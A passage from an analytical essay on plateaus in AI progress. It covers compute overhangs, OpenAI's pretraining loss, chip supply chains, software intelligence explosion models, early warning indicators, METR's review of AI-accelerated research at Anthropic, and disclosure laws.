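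Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute in place of dates, which would help a lot in deciding what kind of stall this was. If OpenAI kept using more compute on its base models and the loss stayed flat, its methods had stopped working at scale. If the training runs stayed the same size, the flat stretch shows only that OpenAI wasn't doing larger runs, either by choice or because it couldn't get them to work.

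GPT-4.5 is some evidence that the known methods had not reached a hard limit. It was larger than its predecessors and an exception to the flat stretch, with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. More compute still improved prediction, but it was expensive, and OpenAI used less of it to train GPT-5. The episode therefore only partly resembles a software-limited plateau. Chips were available and pretraining barely improved, but a company willing to pay could have had a somewhat better base model sooner.

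### The "scaling wall" of 2024 and 2025

At the time, many people took this for the end of scaling. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to learn from. When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, it was expensive and only modestly better than cheaper models, and more people said that scaling had hit a wall. Raschka was among those who disagreed, arguing that pretraining still worked but had become boring compared with the progress in reinforcement learning.

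AI capability kept rising while OpenAI's pretraining stalled, so talk of a wall was wrong about AI as a whole. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, released eleven months apart, had roughly the same pretraining loss. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). According to Techkoll, Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability but hardly changed the loss.

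Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading companies turned to reinforcement learning. A single cause is hard to isolate because, within a few months, developers also began to use more compute for each answer and to have models write out their reasoning. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined did not speed up. It came from WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Developers had not directed much reinforcement learning at such tasks, so the method may have helped mainly where they applied it.

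Reasoning models are probably the closest recent example of the kind of breakthrough Shulman and Sandberg had in mind. Developers could use the method on chips they already had, but overall progress had not stopped when it arrived, so it did not end a general plateau. The gains also came through a series of models over many months, so anyone following the releases could watch them happen. That would be much less true of a single leap.

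### Why the loss began to fall so fast

One explanation for the fall in 2026 is that AI systems had begun to do a good part of the research. According to Mowshowitz, METR's main explanation for the speed-up at Anthropic is the same. OpenAI also has capable agents, and if they were finding better training methods, its models' loss would fall faster.

The rival explanation, from gw, is that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failed scale-ups, using methods and chips it had accumulated. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. The timing fits, since Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in METR's plot. gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for several increases in scale, especially if the runs overlapped. If gw is right,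 ordinary human research, delayed by one broken step, would be enough to produce the fall.

Anthropic's own figures fit the second explanation better, though not decisively. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Techkoll reports METR's view that part of the difference may come from earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling and OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company that had not stalled would have had less to catch up on. The companies used different test data, so nobody can compare the two curves directly, but if AI-assisted research were the main cause at both, one would expect a sharper bend at Anthropic than its figures show. Still, the bend at Anthropic suggests that something besides OpenAI's recovery was happening.

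nostalgebraist (2024) questions the evidence for AI-assisted research at Anthropic in a comment on METR's findings, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. nostalgebraist looks at each company's best models separately. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor, but only in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, so the industry as a whole did not double its speed twice. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should not be the same effect of reinforcement learning, a year later. METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not, so its conclusion may still be right, but the public record fits either explanation.

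This makes catching up the better explanation for most of the steepness of OpenAI's fall, with some contribution from AI-assisted research. The next year or so should help show how much each contributed. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, the fall should slow once it has used up its stored methods and spare chips. OpenAI's post instead suggests that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

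If gw is right, methods and chips accumulated together at OpenAI, whereas in the 2010 argument software stands still while hardware grows. A plateau for lack of ideas may in practice be due to one missing idea or engineering fix, with many lesser ideas that depend on it already available. The plateau would then end more sharply than the growth in chips alone would suggest.

The end of the stall was much less visible in measures of what the models could do. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's capability index bends where the loss does. In a preliminary note that Techkoll summarises, METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model barely changes. The balance between this skill and the strength of the base model has varied over time across OpenAI's models. Gains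 from reasoning may therefore have raised the indices during the flat years, and gains from pretraining afterwards. A stall in one input can end abruptly without an equally abrupt change in capability if gains from another input have been making up for it, but in a true plateau there would be no such gains.

The loss record has attracted attention partly because some developers want to use it as a limit on progress. For that use, it matters that a loss curve can stay nearly flat for three years and then drop within months.

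### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs often end in a leap, there should be examples outside AI. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for them in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), prompted by the objection that a deliberate pause in AI development would create an overhang. Heninger found no clear example of a technology that caught up after an interruption through a burst of faster growth.

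This is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who treats a leap as inevitable, but it is fairly weak evidence about a software-limited plateau. When a war or a depression interrupts a technology, the supporting inputs usually stop growing too, so nothing accumulates for engineers to use later. Most technologies are also physical. A company that designs a better engine still has to build each one, but a company with a better training method can send it to all its data centres the same afternoon. The closest parallels would be other kinds of software developed long after the necessary computers had become common, and those are hard to measure on a single scale.

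By Heninger's standard, even OpenAI's recovery is an incomplete example, because its sudden advance does not seem to have returned the company to its original path. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, within about a year. At that rate, it would have been near 0.6 by late 2026, well below anything OpenAI has reported. This comparison is weak evidence, because it extrapolates from only two models and researchers generally expect loss to fall more slowly as it gets lower.

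### A new paradigm that needs little compute

The breakthrough discussed so far makes large training runs more productive. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, describes a more extreme possibility in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to come from a paradigm that nobody has yet discovered rather than from language models. At its core would be a fairly simple learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain. Training such a system might take very little compute by the standards of today's leading companies.

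Byrnes also expects little warning. Language models acquire much of their skill by imitating human writing, so even a mediocre one is useful, and developers, customers and regulators have watched them improve in stages. A system that had to work everything out for itself, without imitating people, might look like an academic curiosity until it was close to human ability. Byrnes thinks it might then take no more than about 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence.

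The best evidence that a powerful learning algorithm could need little computation is that people have one. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to shape that brain, and it is unclear how much of the result researchers could replace with a simple algorithm. Recent AI history offers limited support. Magic's fiftyfold saving shows that existing systems waste a great deal of computation, but it came from improving the current paradigm. Experiments on older methods found that much of the past decade's progress depended on scale. Researchers have also searched for the brain's learning rules for decades without finding a set that works as well as Byrnes's scenario requires.

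If Byrnes is right, the length of the plateau hardly affects whether someone can take the decisive step, because a small group could take it with a modest number of ordinary chips, and enough of those already exist. The machines accumulated in large data centres would matter afterwards, when their owners decided how many copies of the resulting system to run.

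## What accumulates when chips run short, and how such a plateau ends

A hardware-limited plateau ends when more chips are running, which depends on a chain of factories, building sites and power stations. Most steps in that chain take months, and some take years.

### From the chip factory to a working data centre

An AI chip begins as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. About eight weeks before shipping, the die goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. The buyer then has to install the chips. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, needed about three months for this in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

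A company with a place in the queue therefore waits roughly half a year. The wait is much longer if the existing factories, buildings or power lines are full. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how it grows with the size of a developer's investment:

| What the developer has to wait for | Investment in compute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting existing chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
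| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These are rough figures. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that building a new chip factory takes two to four years. Epoch AI's longer estimate also includes permits and preparation.

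Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, since nobody knows what it would earn. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next. Each round takes longer than the last. At its 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but with the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected this around 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain, and Epoch AI also mentions eight months per tenfold increase and calls four months plausible.

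The slowdown has not yet appeared in the leading companies' spending. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made that forecast. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. These companies can grow faster than chip production because they still use a minority of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies with a fifth of the world's compute quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. A worldwide shortage would therefore hold back universities and smaller companies first, and the leading developers some years later.

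### A shortage that keeps moving

Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its newer figure covers only the capacity added each quarter, which grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that pace, growth in the total will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

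Demand has grown faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate if they all ran one large model. This capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that customers use grows about tenfold. The comparison is rough because many of those tokens come from models of unknown size, and small models need far less compute. Newer chips also have more memory and faster connections, which help AI agents with long tasks. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. Demand still seems to be growing about twice as fast as capacity for these tasks. Rental prices also suggest that demand is outgrowing supply. In spring 2026, renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more than it had several years earlier, although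 old computing hardware normally gets cheaper.

The scarcest part of the supply chain has changed almost every year. In 2023 it was packaging, and in 2024 and 2025 most companies were short of power for their data centres, according to CNAS. Packaging and memory also limited chip production in 2025, when the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. By 2026 the dies had run short too, and TSMC was delaying maintenance to run some machines beyond their planned capacity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the shortage was once again in chips.

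Money may be the next thing to run short. The large cloud companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Hoffman's *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (October 2026) described growing fear among the boom's lenders.

Chip makers were slow to expand because they had lost money on earlier expansions. Repeated booms and busts reduced the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. After the pandemic, manufacturers expanded to meet orders that turned out to be duplicates, because customers had booked the same chips twice to be sure of getting them. TSMC and the main memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand for AI took off. A power shortage can also lead to a chip shortage. A company that expects to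 lack power orders fewer chips, so chip makers have less reason to expand, and chips are scarce when the power arrives. TSMC's chief executive expects supply to meet demand in 2027, while the head of the memory maker SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

The 2026 chip shortage shows how long supply can take to respond, even when customers will pay almost any price. It is not an example of a hardware-limited plateau, though, because the stock of chips kept growing quickly and capability rose faster than before.

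### What developers do without enough chips

A company short of compute can limit how much customers use its models, raise prices, train smaller models or cut research. In 2026 Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours. Researchers also have a stronger reason to get more out of each chip during a shortage.

Chinese developers have been short of chips the longest. The United States has broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and partly relaxed them later that year. China has about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022, including chips made there, and the United States has 72%. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The gap would be wider without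 smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed fairly close to the frontier. In May 2026 the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its design reduces the demands on memory. A language model keeps a record of all the earlier tokens and rereads it to write each new one. Moving this data takes longer than the arithmetic, so processors sit idle much of the time. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed record, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic in the part of the model that uses the record but greatly reduces the amount of data to move.

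Such a design would be useful on anyone's chips, so it is weak evidence that export controls made Chinese researchers more inventive. Magic's fiftyfold saving over DeepSeek is evidence against a strong version of that idea, because it means DeepSeek was still far from the limit of efficiency after years of scarcity. Scarcity may also have reduced experimentation. The Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax devoted a larger share of their research spending to final training runs than OpenAI did, which is consistent with their being able to run fewer experiments, but three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

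The Chinese case is also a poor guide to a worldwide shortage, because Chinese researchers can learn from what better-supplied rivals publish. If everyone were short of chips, nobody would run the large experiments that others could learn from.

The software overhang consists of designs that need a bigger training run, either to show that they work or to be worth using. A method that saves memory doesn't add to it, because developers use the method as soon as it works and its benefit shows up in the next model. For a Chinese developer, the overhang includes recipes that American companies have already proved at a scale it can't reach, and these would probably work as soon as it had the chips. In a worldwide shortage, the designs would be less certain to work, since no one would have tried them at full size.

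### Gradual and sudden arrivals

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, or grew by about 32% a quarter. A 32% rise in training compute would lengthen the time horizon by about 13%, if capability responds as Whitfill and colleagues estimated. When a shortage eases, compute is likely to grow more slowly than that at first, because a new factory takes time to reach full output and a high share of its early chips are faulty. Developers would work through their backlog as the chips arrived, so the gains would probably be spread over several generations of models.

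A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. At the end of 2025 it probably had the equivalent of a little over a million. The deal moved existing chips from one developer to another without adding to the world's supply.

Many chips can come into use at once if another shortage has kept them idle. When power is the limit, finished chips sit in warehouses, and a new grid connection could bring a whole building of them into use within weeks. A plateau caused by a lack of power could therefore end almost as abruptly as one caused by a lack of ideas. Similarly, if an accident closed the packaging plants while production of dies and memory continued, the plants could package the stored parts as fast as their machines allowed once they reopened.

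If an earthquake or a blockade stopped TSMC from making dies for a year, the restored factory would return to its normal output but could not make up the missing year. Its first new chips would ship about four months after it restarted. Builders would have kept finishing data centres and power plants during the stoppage, so the chips would go straight into use. The recovery would be quicker than building a new factory, but still gradual, as each shipment arrived.

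If the United States lifted its export controls, Chinese developers could suddenly gain compute and use it on proven recipes. Renting chips in foreign data centres, where the rules allowed it, could take only days. Buying new chips would take longer, because Chinese buyers would compete with American companies for the same production lines. In March 2026, when uncertainty about the rules held up sales of its H200 chip to China, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to newer chips for American customers. It could move capacity back, but turning the next dies into finished chips would take about 16 weeks. American policy also requires evidence that H200 exports will not reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. While factories are full, lifting the controls would mostly change who gets the chips. Chinese developers might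 catch up quickly, but the best model in the world would not improve much faster and might improve more slowly.

### Whether AI researchers could escape the limit

The main objection to the argument so far is that AI systems could end a hardware-limited plateau before more chips arrive, by starting a software intelligence explosion on the chips already installed. Better methods would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and these would improve the methods further.

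Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, gives the example of a fixed set of chips that can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Within eight months, efficiency in this toy model becomes infinite. If the next doubling instead takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, those doublings take three months and then four and a half, and progress slows toward a halt.

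An explosion requires r above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 35% longer if r is 0.7 and 37% shorter if r is 3. Progress could be fast for a while even without an explosion. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year.

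The best data on r come from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from this number and raise it to 4, because greater efficiency also makes more capable models possible and because developers also improve models after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because experimental compute would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware brings. Finally, they allow for returns that worsen as software improves, which brings their median to 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Most of these adjustments are guesses, and fairly small changes to them would put the median below 1.

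Their simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess that software progress would then be about eight times as fast as before. They give about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress, at the recent overall pace, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. With their median values, the initial jump matters more than the feedback, since the second doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the first. A steady eightfold speed-up would by itself produce four years of overall progress in a year, because they credit software with half of recent progress. The simulation leaves out any pauses for people to understand the new systems or check their safety.

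The main reply to the objection is that experiments need compute. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this one of the strongest arguments against an explosion. A million AI researchers would soon have more designs than the chips could test, and running the researchers would take chips away from experiments. Davidson and Houlden's model includes experimental compute but assumes an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 1. Any lower value would cap the gain from extra researchers. If compute and labour have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.83 would cap it at about 30-fold. Existing estimates are too poor to rule out a value that low or lower.

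AI researchers might find ways around the shortage. As methods improve, an experiment of a given size takes less compute. Small trials can also sometimes replace large ones: OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Researchers could also catch mistakes before a run starts, stop failing runs early, and concentrate on prompting and other methods that need little training. Each new generation of models would still take time to train, but developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten the training. Forethought thinks training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. It estimates that r is between about 0.5 and 2 when hardware is fixed.

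These workarounds are least convincing for methods that pay off only at large scale. Epoch AI points out that earlier studies of the explosion ignored such methods. But it also notes that some studies underestimated how fast software was improving, and correcting that makes an explosion more likely. In a calculation summarised alongside *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Ho and Whitfill, allowing for compute cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below 1. Ho and Whitfill consider the data and assumptions on all sides shaky, and want experiments to settle the matter.

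Data could also limit progress. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues that AI systems need real-world experience to learn skills such as judging which research ideas are promising. Davidson expects companies to buy or create whatever data they need. But collecting experience from long experiments would take chips as well as money.

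An explosion on fixed chips therefore looks possible but less likely than Davidson and Houlden's median suggests, because their largest upward adjustments are speculative and the need for large experiments is well supported. A long hardware-limited plateau would be better evidence on this question than the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which happened while compute was growing. If capable AI researchers worked on a nearly constant stock of chips for two years and progress stayed slow, r would probably be below 1 at that level of capability. Nobody would have that evidence in the first months of the plateau.

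## What would warn that a plateau is about to end

In the first months of a plateau, nobody would know for certain whether ideas or chips had run short. Observers would need to know which it was to decide where to look for signs of the end, because new chips come from factories and building sites that anyone can watch, while new methods come from experiments inside a few companies. They could try several tests to find out, but each can mislead.

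### Telling which limit binds

The most direct test is to train a model with a known recipe and much more compute. If Whitfill and colleagues' estimated sensitivity of 0.45 still holds, ten times the compute should make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A gain of that size would suggest a shortage of chips or of money to buy them, while a tiny gain would suggest that the known methods are exhausted.

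But a botched training run looks much like an exhausted method. Anyone who judged OpenAI's methods by the failed scale-ups that gw describes would have given up on them too early. The test also has to detect a 2.8-fold gain, while METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, spans a factor of 13. Some of that error cancels out if both models attempt the same tasks. Pretraining loss is easier to measure precisely, but it leaves out reinforcement learning and the gains from letting the finished model reason for longer. The developer would need a separate test for each, because extra compute might stop helping in one of the three and keep helping in the others.

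Only a company with a very large computing cluster can run the test at the frontier. Outsiders can compare models of different sizes within an open-weight family, as Whitfill and colleagues did, but those models are smaller, and a method that still works for them may already have stopped working for frontier models.

Outsiders can more easily follow chip rents and usage, but these may not show whether ideas or chips are short, because customers push up rents just as researchers do. A shortage of ideas would reduce developers' demand for research chips, which might lower rents and leave machines idle, while a shortage of chips would keep rents high. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold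 in early 2026. With sales growing that fast, customers could keep the chips busy long after researchers had run out of uses for more.

Low chip rents can also mislead. In a financial crisis, developers might give up chips they could have put to excellent use, and during a power shortage chips sit in warehouses while researchers wait for them. Differences between prices may be more informative than the overall price level. A company can serve customers from many small groups of chips, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips. If rents rose faster for large connected clusters than for small groups, the cause would more likely be research than customer demand. However, the largest developers mostly use data centres that they own or lease for years, so published prices would reflect few of these deals.

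Continued gains in efficiency would suggest that researchers still had ideas but were short of chips. Some of these gains can be measured publicly, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, where participants compete to train a small language model to a set loss in the shortest time on the same hardware. METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less polished research, includes an analysis of how much people and AI agents each contributed to the records. A contest like this misses methods that help only at large scale, and companies keep many of their best methods secret.

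A chip shortage eventually slows efficiency gains too, because researchers can run fewer experiments. Efficiency might therefore be growing slowly a few years into either kind of plateau, but the order of events would help to tell the two apart. If efficiency slowed while compute was still growing quickly, ideas probably ran short first. If it slowed some time after compute did, a lack of experiments is the better explanation.

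If outsiders could see how a laboratory divides its chips between experiments and customers, they would have a good clue to whether it is short of chips or ideas. A laboratory with more promising designs than it can test has a reason to limit its customers' use and give the chips to researchers, while one that has run out of designs would rather earn money with them. But a company about to sell shares may favour customers even when its research is going well, and a laboratory without ideas may run more experiments in desperation to find one. AI agents also make the two uses harder to tell apart, because when a company runs its own model to do research, the chips perform the same kind of work as they do for a paying customer.

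An insider could combine these signs. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides AI-assisted research into steps. More capable models do more research work, which raises total research effort if there are enough chips for experiments, and that effort produces more capable models. In a plateau, the step that failed would be a clue to the cause. Chips would be the likely limit if AI systems did far more work but useful experiments hardly increased, and ideas would be if experiments multiplied but the models barely improved. Davidson thinks recent progress rules out the strongest claims that compute already holds research back, but considers a later bottleneck still plausible. An insider who finds no shortage of chips this year therefore can't assume there will be none next year.

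### The notice each plateau gives

The end of a chip shortage would normally be visible months or years ahead. Chip and memory makers tell investors about new factories, data centre owners apply for grid connections, and satellites photograph the building sites. Analysts can check these sources against each other. For example, a finished data centre without a substation won't be running models soon. Their estimate could be wrong by several months and still leave evaluators time to prepare.

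Existing chips can come into use with much less notice, through a rental deal or a new power line. An observer who had already counted the idle chips would at least know how large the jump could be. The count would not help if AI researchers found a way around the shortage using chips already in use. The first signs would then appear inside the laboratories.

The end of a software-limited plateau would probably begin with a small experiment that went better than expected. Researchers would repeat it at larger sizes for some months, and if it kept working, the next base model would have a lower loss. Kaplan notes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Reinforcement learning would follow, and then the staff would start using the model. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that companies often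 use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. The public would see the advance last, when it might already be helping to produce the next one.

Recent changes of pace have been slow to appear in public evidence. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster around February 2026, but the company published the record only in November. In April 2026, Epoch AI confirmed an acceleration that seems to have begun with the reasoning models of 2024. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to past scores and checked how well each predicted the following six months, a method that can confirm a change only after it has lasted a good while. Many people had noticed the reasoning models long before then, but they couldn't show that the trend had changed.

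An evaluator who received OpenAI's loss figures in real time would have had a much earlier warning. At the new rate, the loss fell as much in about seven weeks as it previously had in a year. In practice, the evaluator would have had to wait for the next model to test, because the record Cotra and Denain analysed has only 13 models since 2022, about one every four months. Loss would also have been an unreliable warning sign. The unusually large GPT-4.5 would have triggered a warning in early 2025 without any breakthrough in methods, and the rise in capability between GPT-4o and o3 would not have triggered one.

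Rumours that a company has been failing to scale up can also help. They tell outsiders that a single fix could release whatever has accumulated in the meantime, though not when that fix will come.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best available test of what an outsider can learn from a laboratory's internal evidence. It measured an acceleration, but an evaluator looking for the end of a plateau would want much the same data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic also gave METR measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and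 forecasts for a future one, according to METR's own description, which Mowshowitz quotes.

Lorica (2026) observes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) of the Associated Press report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR depends on donations and accepts no payment for such work, but that AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of the team, who turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

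METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's capability index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

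METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the change of pace in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is the assessment's most useful finding about which input drives progress, but it does not rule out a role for chips, because a company can also add chips for experiments, which can speed up research without making the final training runs any larger.

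Most of the evidence behind these judgements is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted items. An observer would need these to foresee the end of a software-limited plateau. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

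Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The concern is reasonable, since rivals could use a published estimate of how well a method works to decide what to try. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss has a similar drawback, because it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed it. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid much of this problem if the regulator could keep it secret.

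A company's public estimate can also leave out the uncertainty in its internal one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company stated flatly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

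The assessment surprised many outsiders. Mowshowitz mentions that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could have seen one unusually large step, the Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear when METR added the unreleased models.

### Research speed as an early sign

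Research speed might give an earlier warning than model capability. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with rough arithmetic. Because methods are only one source of progress and the growth of training compute had not sped up, methods would have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If they had supplied half of earlier progress, for example, they would have to improve three times as fast.

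Research labour is only one input to better methods. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and compute stays on its old path, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, then raises this to perhaps ten times because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a speed-up of about twelvefold. On these assumptions, an observer would see a tenfold change in researchers' work but a twofold change in the models.

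This is hard to measure because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026), in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR recommended better surveys and other indicators that would change earlier.

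Output is easier to count than productivity but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa of METR argues from a similar figure that coding agents have made researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate is far below twelvefold, but it is a minimum and leaves out other uses of AI. Since nobody knows the right level, an alarm based on research speed would have to rely on changes in a consistently measured number.

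### Public, voluntary and required indicators

Most signs of a coming hardware expansion are public, but outsiders see almost none of the early signs of a new method unless a company chooses to share them.

| Basis | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Public | factory and data centre construction, grid applications, chip makers' accounts, rental prices, scores of released models, efficiency contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun |
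| Voluntary | pretraining loss, code output, staff surveys, scores of unreleased models, the division of compute, access for outside evaluators |
| Required by law | training compute above a threshold, safety frameworks, reports on new models, serious incidents, some risk assessments of internal use, facts important to investors |

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The larger companies among them must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also tell a state office about critical safety incidents and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations or the developer knows that it will. It must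 also document the compute used in training. METR's guide for laboratory staff also lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws on frontier developers.

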